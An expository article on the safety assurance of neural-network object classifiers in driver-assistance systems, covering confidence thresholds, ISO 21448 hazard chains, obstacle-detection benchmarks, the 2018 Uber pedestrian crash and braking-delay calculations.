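# Safety assurance of neural-network object classifiers in driver-assistance systems

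## What driver-assistance systems ask of an object classifier

Driver-assistance systems steer, brake or give warnings in a road vehicle while a human driver remains responsible for the driving. Many depend on a camera behind the windscreen, often together with a radar, and on software that works out from the images where the lane runs and what is standing in it. The software usually does this with a deep neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Engineers set these values by running labelled example images through the network and correcting it until its output matches the labels. A network that assigns classes to whole images, objects or single pixels is a classifier.

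Such a network makes mistakes, and nobody can find them all by reading its code, because the rules it applies are contained in its adjustable values and were not written by an engineer. Safety assurance is the attempt to show by other means that the total risk from these mistakes is acceptable. This requires as much knowledge of the vehicle as of the classifier, since the same mistake can be harmless in one assistance function and dangerous in another.

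### The functions and the driver

Lane keeping systems steer the vehicle in one of two ways. Lane centring steers continuously towards the middle of the lane. The other form acts only when the vehicle drifts towards the edge, and then steers it back; the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *National Road Vehicle Standard* (2022) describes this as a control function that changes the steering angle "for a limited duration". Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver has chosen and slows down to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but does not steer.

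Automatic emergency braking does nothing in ordinary driving and brakes hard when its software computes that a collision is imminent. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the United Nations rules for approving systems that assist with steering and speed together, defines a risk of imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot avert. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary object reaches that point about 77 metres away, a little under three seconds before impact. Manufacturers of emergency braking systems set their own limits, but the distances are of this order.

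SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the usual scale for sorting these functions, which runs from level 0 to level 5. Driver assistance covers levels 0 to 2.

| SAE level | What the system does | Examples | Who watches the road and steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Automatic emergency braking, lane departure warning | Driver |
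| 1 | Steers or controls speed, continuously | Lane centring or adaptive cruise control | Driver |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed, continuously | Lane centring and adaptive cruise control together | Driver |

A level applies to the features in use at a given moment, so the same car can move between levels within one trip. UNECE notes that a Level 2 system counts as Level 1 while it provides only steering or only speed support.

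SAE's full text excludes emergency braking and momentary lane keeping assistance from the scale because they do not perform any part of the driving on a sustained basis. But the one-page chart in SAE International's *SAE Update* (2021) lists emergency braking under Level 0, and most people see only the chart. PAVE's handout of the same chart, *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), keeps the same examples. In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use the scale and found a gap between the clarity it offers and what these groups understand by it.

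There is no such confusion about who is responsible. NHTSA, the United States road-safety regulator, labels all three kinds of assistance "You Drive, You Monitor". SAE International adds that the system's design, not the driver's conduct, determines the driver's role, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control engaged is negligent but is still the driver.

UNECE keeps the driver responsible throughout, but the driver may not catch the classifier's errors. UNECE concedes that the better a system works, the more its users trust it and the less they supervise it. The regulation therefore requires the vehicle to check for hands on the wheel or eyes on the road, but these checks detect only physical signs and can miss a driver who is looking straight ahead while thinking about something else.

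### One camera frame on its way to the brakes

A car travelling at 100 km/h with a camera that records 30 frames a second covers a little over 90 centimetres between frames. Suppose a piece of lorry tyre lies in the lane 120 metres ahead.

Software prepares the camera's grid of pixels for the network. *The Safety Risks of AI-Driven Solutions in Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Mirzarazi, Danishvar and Mousavi, 2024) lists the usual operations as compressing, resizing, cropping and scaling. Some of these remove detail, which matters for the tyre at 120 metres because it covers few pixels. If the car has a radar, it works in parallel and measures the distance, angle and radial speed of whatever reflects its signal.

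The classifier then processes the frame and, if it works correctly, outputs an object's class and position in the image. Tracking software links this detection to those from earlier frames. If the object was 120.9 metres away one frame ago and is 120 metres away now, the car is closing on it at about 28 metres per second, and the time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) is 4.3 seconds. The tracker uses a series of such frames to establish the object's speed and history, which a single frame cannot provide.

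The planner compares the tracked objects with the path the car is about to take and picks a response, which may be to do nothing. The controls turn the response into brake pressure or steering torque. By then the next frame has arrived, taken from a slightly different position.

Any stage of this path can stop an error from affecting the car. *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) is about highly automated driving, but its distinction between errors and failures also applies to driver assistance. An error is a measurable malfunction of the network, while a failure is a malfunction of the whole system, such as braking for no reason. Not every error leads to a failure. The paper's list of errors includes more than wrong classes. A network can detect the tyre but place it one lane off, or detect it correctly but too late.

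### What kind of answer the network gives

The term "classifier" covers networks with different kinds of output. In whole-image classification, the network gives the entire picture one label, such as "snow". This label may help to decide whether an assistance function should be available, but it contains no position, so it can't be used to steer around an object. In object detection, the network draws a box around each object it finds and assigns a class to the box. In pixel-wise segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel, so that the road surface and lane markings appear as shapes. For an image of 1280 by 720 pixels, this means 921,600 classifications per frame.

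*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) leaves whole-image classification out of its analysis because driving requires the location of lanes and objects as well as their class. The paper is about automated driving, but a driver-assistance function such as lane centring needs the location of lane markings just as much.

The form of the output also determines what kinds of mistakes a network makes. A detector can omit a box, add one, or put one in the wrong place. A segmentation network is more likely to leave a gap in a lane line or label part of a grey lorry's side as road.

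Both kinds choose from a fixed list of classes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which were missing from many data sets when they first appeared on the streets. A detector trained on such data would generally class a rider as a pedestrian. This may be good enough for emergency braking, since the car must brake for pedestrians too. But a planner that predicts pedestrians will move at walking pace could be wrong about the rider's movement.

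A classifier's list of classes often omits drivability, which is whether the car can safely pass over, under or through what its sensors detect. Software then has to infer drivability from the class (for example, treating a plastic bag as drivable but not a concrete block) or from the extent of the segmented road surface.

### The confidence threshold

A network does not produce a bare class. For each candidate it computes a raw score $z_i$ for every class $i$, and a standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

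$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With only two classes, a raw score of 2 for "obstacle" and 1 for "drivable" gives a confidence of 0.73 in "obstacle". The software compares this confidence with a threshold that engineers chose beforehand. If the threshold is 0.5, the software passes the detection to the tracker, but if it is 0.8, the software discards the detection and the planner proceeds as if the road were empty.

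Lowering the detection threshold makes the classifier detect more real obstacles but also mistake more shadows and bridge joints for obstacles. Raising it has the opposite effect. No threshold eliminates both missed obstacles and false detections unless the network separates obstacles from non-obstacles perfectly. The right compromise depends on how the system responds to a detection, because a needless warning light annoys the driver, while needless hard braking on a motorway can cause a collision.

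A confidence of 0.73 can overstate the chance that the obstacle is real. Sämann and colleagues caution that modern networks tend to be overconfident and sometimes assign high confidence to false predictions. A threshold cannot filter those out. Calibration can help to some extent. In the simplest method, temperature scaling, engineers divide all raw scores by one constant before applying the formula. With a constant of 2, the confidence of 0.73 becomes 0.62. But the highest-scoring class stays the same, so temperature scaling does not correct wrong classifications.

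### Four outcomes

Once the threshold has turned confidence into a yes or a no, there are four possibilities. With "obstacle" as the positive class, they form a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Classifier output: obstacle | Classifier output: drivable |
|---|---|---|
| **In reality an obstacle** | True positive: the concrete block counts as an obstacle | False negative, or miss: the concrete block counts as drivable |
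| **In reality drivable** | False positive, or false alarm: the plastic bag counts as an obstacle | True negative: the plastic bag counts as drivable |

The choice of positive class is a convention worth checking in any publication. If "drivable" were the positive class, the overlooked concrete block would be a false positive.

Keeping the four counts separate matters because obstacles are rare. If 100 of 10,000 objects are real obstacles, a classifier that misses 10 of them and raises 50 false alarms is right in 99.4 percent of cases, even though it overlooks 10 percent of the obstacles.

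Mirzarazi and colleagues consider a numerical calculation of risk impractical for networks with many layers. They recommend these four counts instead, as a way to spot hazards that takes less effort and is more immediate. They write that the result must exceed a certain level to ensure safety, but they give no level and no method for deriving one. The matrix also omits how far away the concrete block was, how many frames in a row the classifier missed it, and which assistance function was using its output.

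### From a wrong output to a hazard

An international standard supplies a vocabulary for what lies between a wrong output and a dangerous vehicle. ISO (2022) published it as ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It deals with systems in which nothing is broken and which behave dangerously all the same (a companion standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults). Four of its terms form a chain, and one of ISO's own examples, an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead, fits it well:

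1. The *triggering condition* is the specific circumstance that sets things off. ISO leaves it open in the example; it could be a bend in the motorway that puts the sign straight in front of the camera.
2. The *functional insufficiency* is the weakness that the circumstance activates. Here it is a limit of performance, since the perception software is not accurate enough to tell this sign from a vehicle. It can also be a gap in the specification, as when engineers never listed an uncommon sign among those that the system must handle.
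3. The *output insufficiency* is the wrong result that one component passes to the next, in this case "vehicle ahead".
4. The *hazardous behaviour* is what the whole vehicle then does. It brakes on an open road.

Harm also requires further conditions, such as a car following closely behind and nobody regaining control in time. ISO gives the example of a Level 2 motorway assistant with a camera that watches the driver. One weakness causes the assistant to steer a wrong path, and a second, with its own triggering condition, causes the camera to miss that the driver is inattentive. All of this has to coincide before anyone gets hurt. That is somewhat reassuring, but the safety argument then relies on the driver's attention, so the driver's lapses have to be estimated along with the system's failures.

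A wrong output may also have no effect on what the vehicle does. Abrecht and colleagues describe an automated vehicle that meets a type of stop sign missing from its training data. If the network mistakes it for another sign that requires stopping, the vehicle still stops. They also point out that very different triggering conditions can produce the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A confusion matrix would show the same count for ten misses caused by glare as for one caused by glare and nine by unfamiliar objects.

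### A road closure, an empty lane and an approaching vehicle

Mirzarazi and colleagues illustrate why classification matters with the example of a three-lane road. The car is in lane 1, where a stationary road closure blocks its way several hundred metres ahead. Lane 2 is empty, and a vehicle is approaching in lane 3. They write that if the system misjudges the drivability of these objects or fails to recognise the road markings, the lane keeping assistant could make wrong decisions, "such as unnecessary lane changes or abrupt braking".

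This is an illustration, not a finding. The abstract cites the authors' experience with solutions that showed serious flaws in practice, and the conclusion mentions risks observed in experiments at a leading research centre, but the article describes no such experiment and gives no error rates. According to its data statement, the study created and analysed no new data.

The example also overstates what lane keeping does, since lane keeping alone neither brakes nor changes lanes. Adaptive cruise control or emergency braking does the braking. Changing lanes is a separate function. In the amendment to UN Regulation No 79 reproduced by MarkLines, an automotive information service, a lane change begins when the driver deliberately switches on the indicator, and lane keeping resumes once the car has crossed over. Some of the newer systems under Regulation No 171 can start a manoeuvre themselves,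 but this is also an addition to lane keeping.

The effects of the errors in the example depend on several functions acting together. Suppose that the classifier labels the road closure as drivable. Lane keeping still steers down the middle of lane 1, as it would have done otherwise, because its task does not involve the closure. The danger arises if the functions that control speed rely on the same label and therefore do not slow the car. Now suppose instead that the classifier reports an obstacle in the empty lane 2. If only lane keeping is active, nothing happens. A lane-change function might block a safe lane change, and the car would brake only if the tracker or the planner also placed the phantom object in lane 1.

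Missing the marking between lanes 1 and 2 is the only error in the example that directly affects steering, because lane centring loses one of the two lines it steers between. It can also affect braking if the planner uses the markings to decide which lane an object is in. Missing the vehicle in lane 3 matters only once the car moves sideways.

If "several hundred metres" means 300 and the car is doing 100 km/h, the closure is almost eleven seconds away, and gentle braking at 1.3 m/s² would stop the car in time. The collision does not become imminent by UNECE's definition for another eight seconds. If the classifier has labelled the closure as drivable and adaptive cruise control maintains the set speed, only the driver can respond during those eight seconds.

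## How objects are misjudged as drivable or as obstacles

A classifier can label a road closure as drivable for several reasons, because software can judge drivability in several ways. It can recognise what an object is and look up how to treat that class, mark the pixels that show free road and avoid everything else, or measure whether something rises above the road surface. One vehicle may use all of these methods, and they tend to fail on different objects.

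### Three methods and their weak points

A detector takes a camera image and outputs bounding boxes with classes, and a table specifies how to treat each class. The class can distinguish objects that size cannot, such as an inflated bag and a boulder of equal height. Recognition typically fails on objects that belong to none of the classes. Cityscapes, a set of street images that researchers often use to train such networks, has 19 classes, and neither tyre debris nor lost cargo is among them. A detector trained on these classes may assign such an object the nearest class or report nothing. Reporting nothing is worse, because the planner then receives the same input as for an empty road. The table can also be wrong about an object that the detector classified correctly, for example if it lists cardboard boxes as harmless and the box in the lane is full of tiles.

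Free-road segmentation uses the same image but outputs a mask of the pixels that show road. An unknown object needs no class here, as it only has to look different from road. That is also the weakness, because many harmless things look different from road, and some obstacles don't. Varghese, Hueger and Maag (2026), in *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation*, built a detector of this kind from SAM 2, a general-purpose segmentation network, without training it on driving images. Their software gives SAM 2 three points low in the image as examples of road, two points higher up as examples of something else, and a box around the lower 70 percent of the picture. SAM 2 then computes a raw road score $\ell_i$ for each pixel $i$, which the software converts into an anomaly score:

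$$s_i = 1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-\ell_i}}$$

A raw score of 4 gives an anomaly score of 0.02, and a raw score of −4 gives 0.98. Connected pixels with anomaly scores above 0.5 within the road area become a candidate obstacle. False alarms came from road edges, textured asphalt, manhole covers, lane markings, shadows and the car's own bonnet. The method can also miss an obstacle directly ahead of the car, because one of the three "road" points may land on it.

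Measuring height or depth requires a stereo camera, a lidar (a laser scanner), a radar that resolves vertical angles, or a network that estimates depth from a single image. The output is the position of each visible point relative to the road. This method needs no class and is indifferent to colour and texture, but it struggles with objects that are low or far away. A stereo camera, for instance, finds distance from the shift of a point between its two images. If $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ the spacing of the two lenses and $\delta s$ the error in measuring the shift, the error in the distance $d$ is roughly

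$$\delta d \approx \frac{d^2}{fB}\,\delta s$$

For a stereo camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, lenses 30 cm apart and an error of a quarter of a pixel in matching the two images, the measured distance is uncertain by about 40 cm at 30 metres and by 6 metres at 120 metres.

Varghese and colleagues use depth to check their candidates. A second network estimates depth from the single camera image, and the software compares the median depth inside each candidate with the median in a ring of road pixels around it. The ring is local because the road recedes into the distance. If the two medians are nearly equal, the software discards the candidate as flat.

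The benefit of the depth check depends heavily on the data. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which combines the share of real obstacles found with the share of reports that are correct and is 100 for a perfect detector. On Street Obstacle Sequences (SOS), a set of 20 videos, the check raised F1 from 23.0 to 33.7. On LostAndFound, which shows small obstacles on German roads, F1 rose only from 48.9 to 49.6. The check also discards debris and spills that lie level with the road. Varghese and colleagues consider these less critical than protruding obstacles. That is reasonable for a sheet of cardboard but less so for a patch of oil.

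A much simpler filter did more on SOS. Deleting every candidate smaller than 200 pixels raised F1 from 2.9 to 23.0, because most of the false alarms were small fragments. This filter would be costly at motorway speeds. Suppose the piece of lorry tyre is 60 cm wide and 15 cm high, and the camera again has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. At a distance of $d$ metres the tyre covers

$$\frac{2000 \times 0.6}{d}\times\frac{2000 \times 0.15}{d} = \frac{360{,}000}{d^2}\ \text{pixels}$$

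The tyre covers 25 pixels at 120 metres and does not reach 200 pixels until it is 42 metres away, which at 100 km/h is 1.5 seconds before impact. By UNECE's definition, the collision became imminent 35 metres earlier.

### Five objects

Which mistake leads to a collision and which to needless braking depends on the object.

| Object | Correct response | Error that can lead to a collision | Error that can lead to needless braking |
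|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre debris | Depends on its height | The network takes dark rubber for asphalt, or has no class for it | The network takes a tar patch or shadow for debris |
| Flat metal plate over roadworks | Drive over it | The software treats a plate with a raised edge as flat | The plate's texture or radar echo counts as an obstacle |
| Overhead sign | Drive under it | The software takes a trailer standing across the lane for an overhead structure | The sign counts as an object in the lane |
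| Road-closure barrier | Stop or change lanes | The detector has no class for it, or the software ignores its radar echo | The software places a barrier from the next lane in the car's own lane |
| Electric scooter labelled as a pedestrian | Brake if the paths cross | The planner expects walking pace and responds too late | The planner expects a rider travelling alongside the lane to step into it |

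A free-road network is likely to flag a metal plate on the road as an obstacle because its colour and texture differ from asphalt, while a depth measurement correctly finds nothing above the surface. With a strip of tyre a few centimetres high, the two methods conflict in the same way, but the depth measurement may be wrong. Software that always follows the depth measurement therefore avoids braking for plates but misses some debris. Whether the debris matters also depends on the car's ground clearance, which the image does not show.

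If the classifier labels a scooter rider as a pedestrian, the planner can overestimate the time the rider will take to reach the car's path by about three seconds. A pedestrian six metres from the path, walking at 1.4 metres per second, would need 4.3 seconds to reach it, while a scooter rider travelling the same distance at 20 km/h would need 1.1 seconds.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) links undetected objects to collisions with fatal injuries, and false obstacles to incorrect manoeuvres from which the driver may be able to recover. This difference in outcomes also applies to driver assistance, but the paper's ratings of what a driver can control do not, because they assume a vehicle of SAE Level 3 or higher.

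### Why stationary objects are hard for radar

A radar measures closing speed, the rate at which the distance to a reflecting surface shrinks. If a car is driving at speed $v$, a stationary object at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of travel has a closing speed of $v\cos\theta$. For a car driving at 100 km/h, a barrier straight ahead, a manhole cover, a bridge and a sign gantry therefore all have closing speeds of 100 km/h or slightly less. A car ahead travelling at 80 km/h has a closing speed of only 20 km/h, so it is easy to separate from the background.

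Height distinguishes the barrier from the gantry, but many automotive radars measure vertical angles coarsely or not at all. Seen from a radar half a metre above the road, the lower edge of a sign 5.5 metres up is 2.4 degrees above the horizontal at 120 metres and 5.7 degrees at 50 metres. A 4 percent change in the road's gradient shifts the apparent angle by about as much as the sign's height does at 120 metres.

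A car that braked for every stationary radar echo straight ahead would brake for overhead bridges. Engineers therefore often make the software ignore such echoes, or give them little weight, until the camera confirms an object. This prevents many false alarms, but it also makes the car's response to a real barrier depend on a classifier that may have no class for barriers. Radars with finer vertical resolution reduce the problem.

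### Why moving objects suffer from changing classes

A network's output can change from one frame to the next even though the scene has barely changed. Abrecht and colleagues treat this as a form of brittleness, the tendency of small changes in the input to cause large changes in the output. They note that the network may detect an object only now and then, or with widely varying confidence, which makes tracking difficult.

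When the classifier keeps changing an object's class, the harm to motion prediction is limited if the object is stationary. If the tracker discards a barrier's history and assumes the barrier will stay where it is, the prediction is still correct. Making that assumption about a moving object produces a wrong prediction, and the software needs several more frames to re-estimate the object's speed.

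The best-documented example involves an automated test vehicle rather than a driver-assistance system. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own developmental driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the system's output. The car was travelling at about 70 km/h for most of the reconstructed period.

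| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, beside the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
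| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The sensors detected the woman early, and the system tracked her until the crash. But whenever her class changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. If the new class lasted for a moment, the software combined her positions since the change with a goal typical of that class. For vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane, the typical goal is to travel along the lane. None of the classes the system assigned to her had the goal of crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not consider people crossing away from a crosswalk. In ISO's terms, the crash involved both a gap in the specification and a performance limitation.

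By the time the software determined that the pedestrian was in the car's path, avoiding her required harder braking than its design permitted. The software also suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned about false alarms. The human operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

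Uber's system disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them. In the other three, it reduced the impact speed to less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking logic but not whether Volvo's classifier would have recognised the pedestrian reliably in the dark.

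After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019). This is Uber's assessment of its own software, but the change addresses the cause, since a sequence of positions shows that an object is crossing the road whatever its class.

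A tracker that links detections by their overlap can also lose a moving object. Seen from a stationary car, a dog one metre long running at four metres per second moves 16 cm between frames at 25 frames per second, so its old and new outlines mostly overlap. If the network misses the dog for seven frames, it has moved 1.28 metres by the next detection. The outlines no longer overlap, so the tracker treats the dog as a new object with no speed.

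Varghese and colleagues tested a tracker of this type on SOS and on the Wuppertal Obstacle Sequences (WOS), which contain moving obstacles such as dogs, balls and skateboards. The average position error was 86 pixels on SOS and 408 on WOS, and they attribute the poor result on WOS to how far the objects move between frames. Tracking accuracy, defined as one minus the ratio of errors to real objects, was slightly below zero on both sets because the tracker made more errors than there were objects. The most accurate of the other trackers they compared reached 0.44 on SOS and 0.37 on WOS, but it also uses future frames, which are not available to a moving car.

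Another approach is for the network itself to use several frames. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) compares nine single-image methods with two video methods and introduces a network trained on pairs of consecutive frames to keep the obstacle's outline steady.

### Where the errors come from

Abrecht and colleagues list fourteen safety concerns, or sources of weakness in a network, in four groups: the open world in which the vehicle drives, the data, the characteristics of the networks, and the way engineers evaluate them. The list refines an earlier list of nine concerns, also written for driver assistance, in *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020). Both lists rest on expert judgement about what can go wrong, and neither shows how often each concern causes an error on the road.

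The missing class for tyre debris is an example of incomplete coverage. A data set is a finite sample of a practically unlimited variety of objects, and collecting more data improves coverage of rare objects only slowly. Willers and colleagues write that capturing rare critical situations by chance would require a practically impossible amount of driving. Engineers also can't just list the rare cases in advance, because a network responds to patterns of pixels, and a scene that looks ordinary to a person can be unusual for the network.

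Rare objects also have little influence on training, because training usually gives each example the same weight. An object that appears ten times in a million images barely affects the result, however serious a mistake would be. Abrecht and colleagues point out that a standard training objective does not distinguish between mistaking a person for road and mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers can give dangerous mistakes more weight or show the network more rare objects, but either measure may reduce performance on common objects.

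Willers and colleagues report that networks with a very common type of internal function can assign arbitrarily high confidence to inputs far from their training data. Low confidence is therefore not a reliable warning that an object is unfamiliar to such a network.

If annotators label debris as part of the road, the network learns to classify debris as road, and a test set with the same labelling error counts this mistake as correct. A brittle classifier may recognise a barrier in one frame and miss it in the next when the light changes. A network that was adequate at launch can also become less accurate through drift, without any change to its software, because cameras age and new kinds of vehicle appear, as electric scooters did.

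### How well current methods find unknown obstacles

Researchers test how networks handle unknown objects by training them on ordinary street scenes and then showing them objects that don't belong to any of their classes. LostAndFound has 1,203 images for this test. SegmentMeIfYouCan, a benchmark with a public ranking, has a road obstacle track with 412 test images. According to the survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), these obstacle images cover 12 road, light and weather conditions in Germany and Switzerland. Because the 31 types of obstacle in them all share the single label "obstacle", a high score shows that a method finds objects on the road but doesn't show whether it can tell which of them are drivable.

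The two standard measures both count pixels. Average precision summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to obstacles. The false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection (FPR95) is the share of obstacle-free pixels that the method flags when its threshold is set to detect 95 percent of obstacle pixels.

Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026), in *SAFe*, report the best obstacle result among the methods they compare. Their software models what each known class $y$ looks like to large pretrained networks. It then computes how likely the features $z$ at each place in the image are under all known classes together:

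$$p(z) = \sum_y p(z \mid y)\,P(y)$$

A place where this value is low does not resemble anything familiar. The software averages the scores over each segment and gives the lowest anomaly score to areas that another network classifies as road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky.

de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, adapted an earlier method for the kind of computer that fits in a vehicle. The table also includes RbA, a method from 2023 that Delić and colleagues used for comparison. All values are percentages.

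| Method | Test data | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delić and colleagues | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.5 | 0.04 |
| RbA | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| Varghese and colleagues | SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 51.3 | 3.8 |
| Varghese and colleagues | LostAndFound | 71.5 | 3.2 |
| de Martino and colleagues | LostAndFound, road area only | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| de Martino and colleagues | LostAndFound, whole image | 0.2 | 70.5 |
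| Delić and colleagues | ISSU, obstacles, temporal subset | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| RbA | ISSU, obstacles, temporal subset | 37.9 | 87.9 |

On the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, RbA performs almost as well as the newer method. On ISSU, a large benchmark, it performs far worse than the newer method when both are trained on Cityscapes rather than on ISSU's own training images. Training on ISSU's images lowers RbA's false-alarm rate to 33.7 percent, which is still high. A score of 95 on one set of roads is therefore weak evidence of how well a method will perform on others.

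The collapse on LostAndFound has a different cause. Benchmarks usually score only the area that human annotators have marked as road, but de Martino and colleagues also scored the whole image. There, their network flagged so much of the surroundings that hardly any flagged pixels belonged to an obstacle. The whole-image result exaggerates the danger, because a car need not brake for a false alarm in a treetop. But a car in use has no human annotations, so it must find the road's edge with another network, and the usual score leaves out that network's mistakes.

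Scores also fall when researchers count objects instead of pixels, because a large obstacle no longer outweighs a small one. The average precision of Delić and colleagues' method on road obstacles drops from 95.5 to 41.7 when it must outline each object separately, or to 66.7 if an outline that overlaps the object by half is enough. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) gives a per-object F1 of 70.1 on the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacles, barely above the 69.8 of the method it builds on. The corresponding figure for Varghese and colleagues is 43.2.

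Suppressing false alarms can hide real obstacles. When Delić and colleagues added the step that lowers the score of recognised road and surroundings, average precision on another version of the LostAndFound images rose from 77.2 to 81.3 percent, but FPR95, the false-positive rate when 95 percent of obstacle pixels are detected, worsened from 6.7 to 11.0 percent. The step probably also erased parts of some obstacles, so that detecting 95 percent of their pixels required a much lower threshold.

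If the road fills 500,000 pixels of an image, an FPR95 of 0.04 percent means 200 falsely flagged pixels, and one of 3.8 percent means 19,000. None of these percentages measures how often a car brakes needlessly, because braking depends on whether the flagged pixels form a compact patch in the car's lane and on how many frames the patch lasts.

The most accurate methods are also hard to use in a car because they are slow. Delić and colleagues' software takes 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 214 metres. The version by de Martino and colleagues processes 75 images a second on an embedded computer, but those images are reduced to 640 pixels wide, and its LostAndFound scores come from images 2,048 pixels wide. At the reduced size, the 60 cm piece of tyre at 120 metres is about three pixels wide and less than one pixel high.

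## How a missed or false object becomes a braking error

Every step between the camera and the brakes takes time, and the car keeps moving towards the obstacle meanwhile.

### The steps and their delays

With $d$ for the distance to the object and $v_c$ for the closing speed, the time to collision is

$$TTC = \frac{d}{v_c}$$

For a stationary object, the closing speed is the car's own speed $v$. The stopping distance $s$ has two parts: the distance the car covers during the total delay $t$ before full braking, and the distance it then needs to stop at a deceleration $a$:

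$$s = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car braking from 100 km/h at 6 m/s² travels about 64 metres before it stops. On packed snow, where the tyres might allow only 3 m/s², it travels twice as far.

The delay varies by vehicle. The values below are plausible assumptions for a camera that records 30 frames a second.

| Step | Cause of the delay | Assumed delay |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | The object comes into view between two frames | 0.03 s |
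| Classifier | The network needs time to compute its output | 0.05 s |
| Tracker | The software waits for two further detections before it accepts the object as real | 0.07 s |
| Time to collision | The software uses two more frames to steady its estimate of the closing speed | 0.07 s |
| Brake decision | The time to collision has to stay below the limit for two more frames | 0.07 s |
| Deceleration | Brake pressure takes time to build up | 0.20 s |

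The delays add up to almost half a second, in which the car travels more than 13 metres, so the full stopping distance is about 78 metres. The last row treats an even rise in pressure over 0.4 seconds as 0.2 seconds without braking followed by full braking, a simplification that gives nearly the same result.

Two extra frames for the time to collision is optimistic for a car that has only a camera. Without a radar's measurement of closing speed, the software has to infer the time to collision from the growth of the object in the image. If the object is $w$ pixels wide and grows by $\Delta w$ pixels in the time $\Delta t$, then

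$$TTC \approx \frac{w\,\Delta t}{\Delta w}$$

In the image from a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a stopped car 1.8 metres wide and 64 metres ahead is 56 pixels wide and grows by 0.8 pixels before the next frame. The edges of a detector's box can easily jump by a whole pixel for no reason, so two frames are useless for measuring this growth. Over ten frames the box grows by more than nine pixels, and a one-pixel error changes the measured growth by only about a tenth, but ten frames take a third of a second.

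Software that skips this averaging can brake for a vehicle that poses no danger. Suppose a car 64 metres ahead is travelling at the same speed as the car behind it. If the lead car's box widens by one pixel between two frames, the formula gives a time to collision of 1.9 seconds. This may cause phantom braking even though the classifier detected and labelled the vehicle correctly.

### What a late start costs

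Engineers can allow for a constant delay by making the software act earlier, so the danger comes from additional delay. This occurs, for example, when the classifier misses the object in the last frames before braking should begin.

Braking over a distance $x$ reduces the square of the speed by $2ax$. A car that would only just have stopped in front of the obstacle, but starts braking $\Delta t$ too late, loses a distance of $v\,\Delta t$ and therefore hits the obstacle at

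$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{2\,a\,v\,\Delta t}$$

At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in half a second. If it starts braking half a second late, it has 50 metres left to brake instead of 64 and hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

| Braking starts late by | Frames at 30 per second | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 s | 1 | 12 km/h |
| 0.1 s | 3 | 21 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 6 | 29 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 15 | 46 km/h |
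| 1.0 s | 30 | 66 km/h |

Impact speed rises steeply over the first lost frames, which makes a single lost frame look worse than it is. Impact energy depends on the square of the speed, so each lost frame adds the same amount of energy. At 46 km/h, the car still has a little over a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

These figures also assume that the car has no distance to spare. If the classifier first detects the obstacle at 150 metres, the car has about 2.6 seconds, or 78 frames, before it reaches 78 metres, where the whole process has to start. A few misses during that time do no harm, but the same number at 78 metres would cause a collision.

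### Runs of misses

Trackers can bridge short gaps in detection, so the effect of a missed object on braking depends on how long the gap lasts. If the classifier misses a known object in one frame, the tracker estimates the object's position and keeps it on its list of tracked objects, and the car can brake based on that estimate.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Trapp and Weiss, 2025) gives an example of how missed detections can lead to a crash. An automated car approaches another car that has stopped in its path. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and according to a physics-based calculation, five more misses lead to a crash. A driver-assistance system with a detector and a tracker has the same weakness.

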